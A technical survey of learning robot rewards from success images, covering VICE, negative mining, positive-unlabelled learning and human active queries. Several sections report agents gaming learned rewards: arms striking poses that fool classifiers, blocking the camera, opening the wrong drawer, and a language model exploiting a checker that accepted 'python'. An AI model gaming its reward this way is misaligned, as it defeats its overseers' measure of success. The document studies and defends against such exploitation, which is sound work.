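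If each reward is the log-probability of an event, $\exp(\sum_t r_t)$ is the product of the event probabilities, which is the probability that the event happened at every step. Inverse reinforcement learning is therefore the ALL query with unknown event probabilities, and VICE generalises it by also allowing the ANY and AT queries. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert triggered the event at every step, so it needs full demonstrations. ANY uses the states in which the event first happened, and AT uses the states at step $t^*$. A person can provide these states by photographing finished jobs.

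VICE fits a model $p_\theta(s,a\mid e=1)$ to the examples by maximum likelihood. Each update makes the examples more probable under the model and samples from the model less probable. VICE draws these samples from its policy, and it alternates between training the policy and training a classifier to separate the policy's states from the examples. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) had shown that a sample-based form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to training a generator against a discriminator if the discriminator also receives the generator's density.

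VICE builds this density into the classifier:

$$D_\theta(s,a)=\frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. This form comes from an earlier method for demonstrations, described by Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It solves a problem with ordinary discriminators. Once the policy reproduces the data perfectly, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so it no longer distinguishes good states from bad ones. In VICE's formula, an output of 0.5 means that $p_\theta(s,a)$ equals $\pi(a\mid s)$, which still ranks the possible actions.

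The theory doesn't fully match training from photographs, for two reasons. First, the formula requires actions, which a photograph of a finished job doesn't contain. Eysenbach and colleagues left actions out of the classifier when they ran VICE as a comparison. Second, the derivation treats all states as equally common, while the negatives come from the states the policy visits. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the negatives, so the learned event probabilities are only approximate.

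### When the examples are unbalanced

Fu and colleagues describe the objective of the step that learns from examples as "imitation". The policy learns to produce the same kinds of states as the examples, in the same proportions. The person who provides the examples may not have intended those proportions to mean anything.

With an ideal classifier, the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$ equals $\log(p/q)$, where $p$ is the distribution of the success examples and $q$, in VICE, is the distribution of the policy's own states. Averaged over those states, the reward is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p$, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. This average is 0 if they are the same and negative otherwise, so the best policy reproduces the distribution of the examples.

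Take the robot that may put a book into either of two free slots. Suppose 90% of the success examples show the book in the first slot, perhaps because it was closer to the camera. To keep the numbers simple, assume that every attempt ends with the book in one of the slots and that only the final state counts:

| How often the policy uses each slot | Reward for first slot | Reward for second slot | Average reward |
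|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.59 | −1.61 | −0.51 |
| 90% / 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 98% / 2% | −0.09 | 1.61 | −0.05 |

A policy that uses both slots equally earns more reward for the first slot, so training shifts it toward that slot. Once it uses the first slot more than 90% of the time, the second slot earns more and training pushes the policy back. The person would have been happy with any of these policies, but VICE gives the lowest average reward to the one that uses both slots equally.

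A fixed classifier can turn the imbalance into an even stronger preference. Suppose the negatives include some finished jobs that nobody marked as successes, so that 5% of the negatives show the book in the first slot and 5% show it in the second. The ideal scores are then 0.95 for the first slot and 0.67 for the second, with log-odds of 2.89 and 0.69. Because these rewards don't change as the policy changes, the best policy uses the first slot every time. Tsao and colleagues show that the average log-odds reward equals the policy's divergence from the negatives minus its divergence from the successes, so the policy gains by differing from the negatives as well as by imitating the successes. With PAKT's threshold of 0.85, the second slot would earn no reward.

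If the negatives contain no finished jobs, both slots score close to 1, so the imbalance does little harm. In VICE, finished jobs inevitably appear among the negatives as the policy improves.

The robot's abilities can add to the problem. In an example from Eysenbach and colleagues, a person usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot's own data come more often from the shelf near the floor. The high shelf is common among the success examples and rare among the negatives, so the classifier would score it higher, although it may be much harder for the robot to reach.

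They also propose a worst-case version, which chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable assumption about $p_U$. This encourages the agent to reach many of the success examples and not only the easiest ones, so it still has something to fall back on if some examples turn out to be mislabelled. But it doesn't remove the preference for the first slot. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that it amounts to minimising another measure of the difference between the policy's states and the examples, the squared Hellinger distance. For the two slots, the worst-case value is proportional to

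$$\left(\sqrt{0.9\,u}+\sqrt{0.1\,(1-u)}\right)^2$$

where $u$ is how often the policy uses the first slot. This is 1 for $u=0.9$, 0.9 for a policy that always uses the first slot, and 0.8 for one that uses both equally.

A person who notices the imbalance can correct it by photographing both slots equally often, or by giving each photograph of the second slot nine times the weight. They would have to do the same for everything else that varies between the photographs. If the arm is parked on the left in most of them, a policy that matches the examples will learn to park it there too.

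## Classifier exploitation and the choice of negatives

A classifier that does well on test photographs can still be an unsafe reward, because an agent in training visits far more states than the test covers.

Suppose a classifier recognises every success and wrongly accepts only 0.1% of failures. A test on 200 photographs of failures would most likely find no mistakes. But a robot can pass through 100,000 states while it learns. If nearly all of them are failures, about 100 failures will be rewarded as successes, which may be more than the number of real successes at this stage. Training then pushes the policy towards those failures.

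### How training multiplies rare mistakes

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a formula that shows how far this can go. Assume that training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The best policy then produces each attempt $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(\tau)$ is its probability under the initial policy, $r(\tau)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Take an agent that at first succeeds in one attempt out of 10,000 and fools the classifier in one out of 1,000. Accepted attempts earn 1 and all others earn 0. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the weight of every accepted attempt by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000:

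| Outcome | Reward | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 1 | 0.01% | 9% |
| Failure that the classifier accepts | 1 | 0.1% | 87% |
| Failure that the classifier rejects | 0 | 99.89% | 4% |

The classifier labels 99.9% of attempts correctly before the agent is trained and mislabels 87% afterwards, although the classifier itself has not changed. The success rate also rises, so someone who tracks only that rate would think the reward works.

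A failure can become more common during training even if it scores lower than a success. Luo and colleagues show that when a strong penalty keeps changes to the policy small, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of the attempts it can replace. Early in training, most attempts achieve nothing and score low, so even a failure with a mediocre score can become more common.

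### What exploitation looks like

Singh shows a video of an arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker, with a classifier's success probability as the reward. The arm moved peculiarly and did not complete the task, but the classifier put the probability of success at 1.0. According to Singh, this happened because the negatives included no images of this kind.

A single video is not enough to show how common the problem is. Singh and colleagues also trained policies for three tasks on a real arm with rewards from a naive classifier, which they trained once and never updated. The policies failed in all ten trials of each task. Policies can also fail because the reward gives the robot too little guidance, so exploitation may not explain all of these failures.

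Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe three clearer cases, all in simulation. Their reward models had learned to predict a numerical reward from images, a slightly different task from recognising success. A two-legged walker struck a walking pose and stood still. An arm meant to lift an object dropped it, but still earned a high reward because the gripper had left the camera's view. Another arm, meant to stack cubes, blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

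Other exploits look quite sensible. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that takes video frames and a written instruction and outputs a probability of success. For comparison, they also trained the arm on the simulator's own measure of whether the task was complete. These are the results of five training runs with each reward:

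| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Trained on the simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% |

On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure was still high because only about 17% of failures involved the wrong drawer, and Robometer scored successes above the other failures about 90% of the time. Successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, both well above the 0.32 average for all attempts, so both outcomes became more common.

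The effect also appeared on a real arm. In 120 trials per condition, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the policies trained on Robometer 24.2%, and those trained on the simulator's measure 10.0%. The gap between the two rewards is quite uncertain (14 points, give or take about 10), but it is in the same direction as in simulation.

Robometer learned from a large collection of robot videos, while a success classifier learns from one person's photographs, so the numbers won't transfer directly. But the weakness is the same one the bookshelf classifier had when its negatives never showed the wrong book in the right slot.

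General-purpose vision-language models have the same problem. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro to reward robots that started from random behaviour, and compared the progress the models reported with the robots' actual progress. In most failures, the models reported high progress when the robots had made little. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task. The mistakes can be elementary. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it. Newer models have since replaced these and may make fewer such mistakes.

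### Errors the agent can reproduce

Work on language models suggests more precisely which errors matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers that reward a language model for correct answers. Random errors mostly slowed learning. In one experiment, researchers flipped the reward on 40% of the questions, and accuracy on a mathematics test still reached 72%, compared with 76% without flips. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

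With a camera, a random error would be a flicker that makes the classifier accept one image and reject a nearly identical one a moment later. An agent can't learn to cause this. The odd arm pose fools the classifier every time, so the agent can learn to exploit it, like the word "python". A classifier's error rate doesn't distinguish these two kinds of mistake.

Most audits of checkers use a fixed set of answers. Gupta and Joshi suspect that this understates how often a model in training will produce exploitable errors, although they note that nobody has measured it directly.

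For robots, Luo and colleagues propose a test based on the policy's own behaviour. Before training, the initial policy makes between 120 and 512 attempts, and a person or a simulator sorts them into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The prediction was correct in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made it in advance in seven. In a cube-stacking task, they predicted an increase for one of three arrangements. The share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

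The test covers only failures that the initial policy produces and that someone thought to put in a separate category. It would miss an arm pose that first appears halfway through training.

### Choosing negatives by hand

The pushing classifier failed on a kind of image missing from its negatives, so an obvious remedy is to collect better negatives. For each assembly task in *PAKT*, an operator recorded about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives before training. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a part inserted only halfway, a part sitting crookedly, or a memory module touching the wrong slot. According to *PAKT*, these images reduced false positives. For some tasks in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the operators also recorded extra images of the kinds the classifier tended to get wrong.

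Schroeder and colleagues tested how much failed attempts matter when training their reward model. The model normally trains on expert videos and on videos that depart from the expert's behaviour, for example through random movements. When they trained it only on expert videos and some simple reversed clips, exploitation increased substantially, and the model gave too much reward to states that merely looked close to the goal.

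People can photograph the near misses they think of as negatives, but probably few would think of an arm in a strange pose. According to Singh and colleagues, a fixed classifier is safe from exploitation only if its negatives cover the whole state space. With ten positions per joint, an arm with seven joints has ten million poses, not counting the possible positions of the mug.

In a simulator, some exploits can be prevented without new negatives. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those. If the arm had opened the wrong drawer, the new images showed that drawer as it was at the start. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points, about as much as training on the simulator's own measure, and left wrong-drawer failures at 16%. This reset isn't possible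 in a real kitchen, and it can't help when the exploit is an odd pose of the arm itself.

### Negative mining

Taking the negatives from the agent's own attempts, as VICE does, is called negative mining. Fu and colleagues run it as a loop:

1. The person supplies success examples. The program starts with an untrained policy and an untrained classifier.
2. The policy controls the robot for a while, and the program stores the states that it visits.
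3. The program labels all of these states "not success", without anyone looking at them.
4. The classifier trains to separate the success examples from these negatives.
5. The policy trains on the updated reward.
6. The program returns to step 2.

In the pushing case, the odd arm pose would earn a high reward at first, so the policy would return to it more often. The pose would then become common among the negatives, giving the classifier more training data to correct its mistake. Because the pose never occurs among the success examples, the ideal classifier scores it 0 as soon as it appears among the negatives. The policy would then no longer be rewarded for the pose and would have to try something else.

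With the discriminator introduced earlier, VICE's log-odds reward splits into two terms:

$$\log D_\theta-\log(1-D_\theta)=\log p_\theta(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The term $\log p_\theta(s,a)$ is what the classifier has learned about success. The term $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ is larger for actions the policy rarely takes, so it encourages variety.

Singh and colleagues adapted this loop to real robots. They use only the learned term as the reward, because their learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, already adds a bonus for varied actions. Images of completed tasks don't include actions, so they sample actions for them from the current policy. They also take negatives from the replay buffer, which stores past experience, not just from the latest attempts. This saves robot time and should make it harder for the policy to return to an old way of fooling the classifier, since images of it remain in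 the buffer.

The loop needs no human input after the start, but it does need many success examples. Singh and colleagues say image-based tasks usually require around 50,000. With only a few, the network can memorise the photographs and reject everything else. Extra labels from a person during training can considerably reduce the number of examples needed.

### VICE against a naive classifier

Fu and colleagues compared three rewards on the earlier maze, crawling and pushing tasks (Maze, Ant and Pusher). They trained the naive classifier once, on the success examples and an equal number of states from a random policy. VICE used the same success examples but took its negatives from the policy being trained. The true binary reward was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere, so computing it requires the exact position of the agent or object.

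Maze used 64-by-64-pixel images as observations and 1,000 success examples. Ant used joint angles and coordinates instead of images, with 500 examples and a goal 3 m from the start. Pusher used images and joint readings, with 10,000 examples. The table gives the mean final distance to the goal over five trials, with the spread between trials in brackets:

| Task and query | VICE | Naive classifier | True binary reward |
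|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Maze, ANY | 0.23 (0.15) | 0.37 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant, ALL | 0.64 (0.32) | 2.71 (0.75) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Ant, ANY | 0.62 (0.55) | 3.93 (1.56) | 1.01 (1.55) |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

VICE had a smaller mean distance than the naive classifier in every row. The difference is large in Ant and Pusher, but in Maze it is smaller than the spread between trials, so it is weak evidence. With the ANY query, the Ant trained on the naive classifier started 3 m from the goal and ended farther away on average.

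VICE beat the true binary reward in Ant and Pusher. A binary reward is the same everywhere outside the goal region, so an agent that hasn't yet succeeded learns nothing from it, while a classifier's score can rise as the agent approaches the goal. The result therefore doesn't mean that VICE's classifier recognises success better than the simulator does.

The comparison with the naive classifier supports negative mining, but it doesn't establish why VICE did better. VICE's classifier is trained on more data, and it keeps changing during training. We also can't tell from the final distance whether an agent exploited the naive classifier or received a reward too flat to learn from. The naive classifier was also a weak baseline because its negatives came from a random policy. It would probably have done better with *PAKT*'s hand-picked near misses.

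### When the agent starts to succeed

Step 3 of the loop labels everything the policy does as a failure. These labels are nearly all correct at the start, when the robot almost never succeeds. As the policy improves, more of them are wrong because its successes are also labeled as negatives.

Suppose the state from the earlier example, which makes up 20% of the success examples, shows a book in a free slot. As the policy learns to put the book there, the state's share of the negatives might rise from 5% to 60%. The ideal score then falls from 0.8 to 0.25, and the log-odds reward from 1.39 to −1.10. The reward becomes a penalty even though the agent has only become better at putting the book in a permitted slot.

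This is arguably harmless. In Singh's account, the loop runs until the classifier can't distinguish the policy's states from the success examples. Every state in the examples then has an ideal score of 0.5, while a state that occurs only among the negatives still has a score of 0, so success still scores higher. A score below 0.5 only pushes the policy from one good arrangement towards another, as in the earlier example with two slots.

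The argument holds for states where the job is finished, taken as a group. If these states make up all of the success examples and a share $u$ of the policy's states, their score is $1/(1+u)$, which never falls below 0.5. If the robot spends the first 20 of 50 steps fetching the mug and leaves it on the coaster for the other 30, $u$ is 0.6 and the score is about 0.63.

But a fixed threshold can still fail when combined with negative mining. At a threshold of 0.85, success states stop earning reward once they make up more than about 18% of the states the policy visits. *PAKT* avoids this by freezing its classifier before policy training begins. If it used negative mining with the same threshold, the robot would lose its reward just as it became competent.

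A real network also differs from the ideal classifier because it learns from a limited number of examples. Even if the agent's finished jobs look just like those in the photographs, the network can still lower its training error by using irrelevant differences, such as the lighting or the exact position of a spoon. Xu and Denil observed this in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which runs a similar loop but uses full demonstrations as its positives. In the lifting task, the GAIL classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on, but as training continued it accepted fewer and fewer unseen demonstrations of the same task, even though these were all successes. The equilibrium argument is weak if the classifier has stopped recognising success by the time the agent achieves it.

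### Treating the agent's states as unlabelled

Xu and Denil address this by treating the agent's states as unlabelled rather than negative, because the policy produces an unknown mixture of successes and failures. Learning a classifier from positive examples and such a mixture is called positive-unlabelled learning.

Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the mixture. If the agent's successes look like the success examples, the density of its states is $q=\eta p+(1-\eta)n$, where $n$ is the unknown density of its failures. This makes it possible to calculate an average over the failures without having identified any of them:

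$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{n}[-\log(1-D)]=\mathbb{E}_{q}[-\log(1-D)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log(1-D)]$$

The right-hand side takes the average over everything the agent did and subtracts the part that is due to its successes. Using this in place of the usual term for negatives gives the loss set out in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020):

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{q}[-\log(1-D)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log(1-D)]$$

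Solving for each state separately gives an ideal score of $\eta\,p(s)/q(s)$, with a maximum of 1. If the assumptions hold, this is the probability that a visit to $s$ is a success, which is what the score should mean.

For finished jobs as a group, the ideal scores compare as follows:

| Finished jobs among the agent's states | Negative mining | Positive-unlabelled, correct $\eta$ | Positive-unlabelled, $\eta$ fixed at 0.5 |
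|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

With the correct $\eta$, the score of a success doesn't fall as the agent improves. But nobody knows the correct $\eta$, and it changes during training. Xu and Denil acknowledge that it should rise as the policy improves, but they keep it fixed. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* also uses 0.5 throughout, but its agent learns from recorded experience, so at least the correct value doesn't change.

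If $\eta$ is set too high, the estimated loss on failures can become negative, which is impossible for a real loss, and a flexible network will drive it down further. Xu and Denil therefore use a version of the loss that keeps this estimate from falling below zero, apart from a small tolerance. If the agent has never succeeded but $\eta$ is 0.5, a classifier that gives 0.99 to the success examples and 0.9 to everything the agent does has an estimated loss on failures of exactly zero. The loss then no longer pushes the 0.9 down, even though all of those states are failures.

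Xu and Denil found both kinds of error in the lifting task. The classifier tended to label every trajectory a failure when $\eta$ was low and a success when $\eta$ was high. At $\eta = 0.5$, it classified the test trajectories correctly, and the policy performed best. They found this value by trying several and report that the best choice depends on the task and the number of demonstrations. Repeating that search requires a way to tell which of the resulting policies is good, which the classifier was supposed to provide.

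The experimental results are still encouraging. Xu and Denil used 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking, with five trials per method. All methods nearly matched the expert at walking. At lifting, the positive-unlabelled version also did, and it learned faster than GAIL. At stacking, it beat GAIL by a wide margin but fell short of the expert. Its classifier accepted all the demonstrations, including those it had not trained on, and rejected nearly all the failures. The policies received exact positions instead of images, which made the tests much easier than learning everything from a camera.

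Positive-unlabelled learning doesn't help if the agent favours one of several good outcomes. The state that makes up 20% of the examples and 60% of the agent's states scores 0.17 with $\eta=0.5$, lower than the 0.25 it gets with negative mining. The formula assumes that the agent's successes are distributed like the examples, so it counts most visits to this state as failures.

Xu and Denil also used the same idea against exploitation. They trained a classifier to recognise states similar to the reward model's training data, and set the reward to zero in all other states. The reward then dropped to zero as soon as the lifting arm's gripper left the camera's view. In the stacking task, the policy reached the best possible performance. Using the lowest prediction from several reward models, a more familiar safeguard, worked at first in the walking task but then failed because none of the models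 was reliable in the states the agent had found.

*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) updates a success classifier while a real robot learns and an operator confirms some of its successes. Only confirmed images are labeled positive, and the rest are provisionally labeled negative. The classifier's own predictions never make an image a positive, so its false positives don't become positive training examples.

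Treating unconfirmed successes as negatives biases the classifier towards rejection. If the operator confirms 90% of the successes in one part of the table and 45% in another, the classifier learns to score successes 0.9 in the first and 0.45 in the second. Zhang and colleagues accept this bias because a false positive ends the episode and corrupts later training. They measure how often the classifier agrees with the operator's confirmations, which isn't quite the same as how often it recognises success.

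### Stopping at the first success

If the trouble comes from successful states among the negatives, one option is to collect fewer of them. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) ends an episode early, once the classifier's scores suggest that the agent has succeeded, so the negatives don't include the rest of the episode, which would have been mostly successful states.

The study compared this rule with 50-step episodes and with a rule that used the true task reward to decide when to stop. Stopping on the true reward clearly worked best. This supports the idea that successful episodes teach the classifier irrelevant associations, but it also means that the practical version, which uses the classifier to decide when to stop, gets only part of the benefit. The classifier has to recognise success well enough to protect its own training data, and a false positive ends the episode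 too early.

In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), the agent ends the episode with a "done" action. Without this action, success on one task dropped to around 15%. Shorter episodes also give the agent more attempts for the same amount of experience, so cleaner negatives explain only part of the gain.

### Thresholds and error corrections

Raising the threshold for success is the simplest defence against false positives. The robot system in *VLAW* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge whether an attempt succeeded. When the model only answered yes or no, it classified too many failed attempts as successes. *VLAW* therefore counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. Zhang and colleagues also require the score to stay above a high threshold for several frames in a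 row, so that a single misjudged frame does not produce a reward.

These measures filter out false positives that have low scores or are brief, but they can miss those with high scores that last. The arm in Singh's video had a score of 1.0, which passes any threshold, and a robot that can reach an odd pose can usually hold it for several frames. Robometer recommends ending the episode as a success once the predicted probability exceeds 0.6. When Luo and colleagues applied this cut-off to attempts at the drawer task, 89% of the failures with the wrong drawer passed it, but only 73% of the successes did. When failures score higher than successes, raising the threshold can increase the share of failures among the accepted attempts.

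It is also possible to correct the reward for the classifier's known error rates. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents that operate a computer through its screen. A vision-language model looked at the final screenshot and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Using separate tasks with known outcomes, they estimated how often the evaluator accepted failures ($e_-$) and rejected successes ($e_+$) on each operating system, and replaced its verdict $\tilde r$, which is 1 or 0, with

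$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

If both error rates are 10%, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. Over many attempts, the average reward approaches the true success rate if the error rates stay constant. The corrected reward produced success rates 5.1 percentage points higher on average than the raw verdicts did.

The correction can't stop exploitation, however. It applies the same two numbers to every attempt on an operating system, so it rescales the reward without changing which attempts earn more, and an accepted failure still earns as much as a real success. An agent that learns to produce misleading screenshots also raises $e_-$ above the value that Sumyk and Kosovan measured beforehand. The improvement probably comes from how the learning algorithm responds to the size and sign of the reward.

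## Asking a person to label outcomes

Thresholds and error corrections can't remove a mistake that scores high and lasts, but a person who looks at the image can often spot it at once. A robot produces too many images for anyone to label them all, so the program has to choose which few to show. Singh and colleagues call such a request an active query, and their method reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ):

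1. The person supplies some labelled images, and the classifier trains on them.
2. The robot practises, with the logarithm of the classifier's success probability as its reward.
3. After a fixed number of steps, the program picks the image with the highest score since the last query and asks the person whether it shows success.
4. The image and the answer, yes or no, join the classifier's training set, and the classifier trains again.
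5. The robot goes on practising with the updated reward.

The program recomputes the rewards whenever it draws old experience from the replay buffer, so an answer also changes what the robot learns from past attempts. Singh and colleagues set the interval between questions based on the expected length of training and the number of questions they were willing to answer. On the real robot it was 250 or 500 steps, or one question every two to five minutes.

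### Why ask about the highest score

Active learning, the field that studies which examples are worth labelling, usually favours the examples a classifier is least sure about. One standard measure is entropy, which for a yes-or-no verdict is highest at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. An invented example shows what each rule would ask about:

| Image from the robot's practice | Score | Reward (log of the score) | Entropy in bits |
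|---|---|---|---|
| Arm in an odd pose, mug nowhere near the coaster | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| Mug half on the coaster | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1.00 |
| Mug at the far end of the table | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.29 |

The entropy rule selects the mug at the edge of the coaster for labeling. It ranks the obvious failure above the odd pose because the classifier is more confident about the pose. But the pose earns the highest reward of the three, so training will push the policy toward it. The highest-score rule selects the pose first, and the person's "no" removes the error that matters most.

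Singh and colleagues ask about high-scoring images because they only need to stop the classifier from rewarding failures, and only a high-scoring image can be a false positive. Failures are also easy to collect, so asking about an image the classifier is unsure about will usually add one more negative example of little value. Asking about a high-scoring image is more likely to find a real success.

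Singh and colleagues say that the entropy rule didn't produce very good results in practice, but they give no figures. With their own rule, the person labels the highest-scoring image. If the classifier wrongly gives a low score to a book in the second slot, that image will rarely be selected, and the person may never get to correct it. Once the robot succeeds regularly, many questions will also be about successes that the classifier already recognises. Singh and colleagues suspect that a better rule, perhaps one that measures uncertainty about the network's parameters, could reduce the number of queries.

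In related work on preferences, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people choose the better of two short clips of an agent's behaviour. According to a survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), the researchers trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions varied most. Because networks often extrapolate differently, this could catch an odd arm pose that a single network scores with high confidence, but it would miss a mistake that all the networks share.

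### Adding the answers to VICE

With one question every 250 steps, RAQ trains its classifier on only 0.4% of the robot's images. VICE uses all the images as negatives, but it can memorise a small set of success examples. Singh and colleagues therefore combined the two methods into VICE-RAQ.

Singh and colleagues first had to make VICE practical on a robot. The original version needs millions of steps and is on-policy, meaning it learns only from the current policy's attempts and then discards them. The off-policy version described earlier also draws negatives from older policies' attempts in the replay buffer. Strictly, each old state should be weighted according to how likely the current policy is to visit it. They leave out this weighting, as earlier work on imitation had done without harm.

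The other obstacle was that VICE's classifier takes actions as input, and photographs don't include them. Singh and colleagues argue that sampling the actions from the current policy doesn't change the result of training, because by the end the policy's actions match those an expert would have taken.

The queries work as in RAQ, except that only a "yes" has any effect, which is to add the image to the success examples. After a "no", the program does nothing because the image is already among the negatives. An image labeled "yes" is therefore in both sets, but this does little harm at first. If both sets carry equal weight, an image that appears once among 81 success examples and once among 6,200 negatives has an ideal score of about 0.99.

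The questions in RAQ mainly expose false positives, but negative mining does that in VICE-RAQ, so the questions there supply new success examples instead. These examples have an advantage over the person's photographs because they show the arm and the objects as they look when the robot itself has done the task. Any improvement of VICE-RAQ over VICE must come from these additional positives. Singh and colleagues don't report how many of the answers were "yes", so we can't tell how few were enough.

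### Simulated tasks

Singh and colleagues first compared the methods on a simulated arm that saw only colour images of 48 by 48 pixels. Each task came with 10 success examples, and they trained every method five times with different random seeds:

- In the pushing task, the mug had to end up within 3 cm of the goal. The program asked one question every 25,000 steps.
- In the door task, the arm had to open a cabinet door to 45 degrees with a hook. The program asked every 10,000 steps.
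- In the picking task, the arm had to lift a tennis ball and hold it within 3 cm of a point 20 cm above the table. The program asked every 1,000 steps.

VICE-RAQ did best overall. In the pushing task, VICE-RAQ and VICE solved all five runs, while RAQ, the naive classifier and a true binary reward succeeded in only some. (However, the caption to the learning curves describes RAQ as comparable to VICE-RAQ on this task.) In the door task, VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% success across the seeds. VICE and RAQ each solved some runs and failed others, and the naive classifier and the binary reward failed in all runs but one. Results in the picking task were similar, with VICE slightly ahead of RAQ.

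The binary reward comes from the simulator and contains no false positives, yet agents trained on it failed about as often as those trained on the naive classifier. So some of these failures occurred because the agent never found a success to learn from, not because it exploited the reward.

### The real robot

On the real arm, the person supplied 80 success examples for each task. The training runs differed in length:

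| Task | Steps | Robot time | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 6,200 | about 90 minutes | 25 |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 25,000 | about 4 hours | 50 |
| Put a book into a free slot | 19,000 | about 3 hours | 75 |

Singh and colleagues then tested the finished policies in ten trials per task:

| Task | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Naive classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
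| Draping | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bookshelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Ten trials per policy can establish large differences but not small ones. If a policy succeeds in all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 69% to 100%. The interval is 26% to 88% for six successes and 0% to 31% for none. The gap between 100% and 0% is therefore real for these particular policies, but the gap between 100% and 60% is less certain. If two equally good policies had ten trials each and failed four times in total, all four failures would fall on the one we expected to be worse about 4% of the time.

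More trials would not settle how good the methods are, because all ten trials test the same trained policy, and another training run might have produced a better or worse one. Singh and colleagues report no repeated training runs on the real robot. In simulation, VICE and RAQ varied a lot between seeds, so a 0% in the table may come from an unlucky training run. VICE solved the simulated pushing task every time but failed every trial of the real one. I would not read much into the ranking of RAQ and VICE, which flips between pushing and the bookshelf. The more notable result is VICE-RAQ's success in all 30 trials, which is in line with the simulations, where it was also the most consistent method.

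### The bookshelf

The bookshelf task is the hardest to describe with a single goal image because the book can go in any of several free slots. The arm starts each attempt holding the book at a random position in front of the shelf. The 80 success examples show the book in different slots. During training, the program showed the person images of the robot's own attempts, and the person answered "yes" or "no" to each. A book in any of the free slots got a "yes".

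Singh and colleagues report that the trained robot usually put the book into the nearest slot, because this earned the most reward from the classifier. In the two attempts they show, the arm starts on the right in one and on the left in the other, and it puts the book into different slots.

The robot probably prefers the near slot because it collects a reward at every step, so shelving the book sooner leaves more high-scoring steps. Suppose an attempt lasts 50 steps, and a shelved book earns 2 points more per step than an unshelved one, whichever slot it is in. If the near slot takes 10 steps to reach and the far slot 20, the near slot brings 80 extra points and the far slot 60. The robot would therefore favor the shorter route even though nobody told it to. This preference would disappear if the classifier gave a book in the far slot about 2.67 points more per step than an unshelved one,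 which an unbalanced set of photographs could cause it to do.

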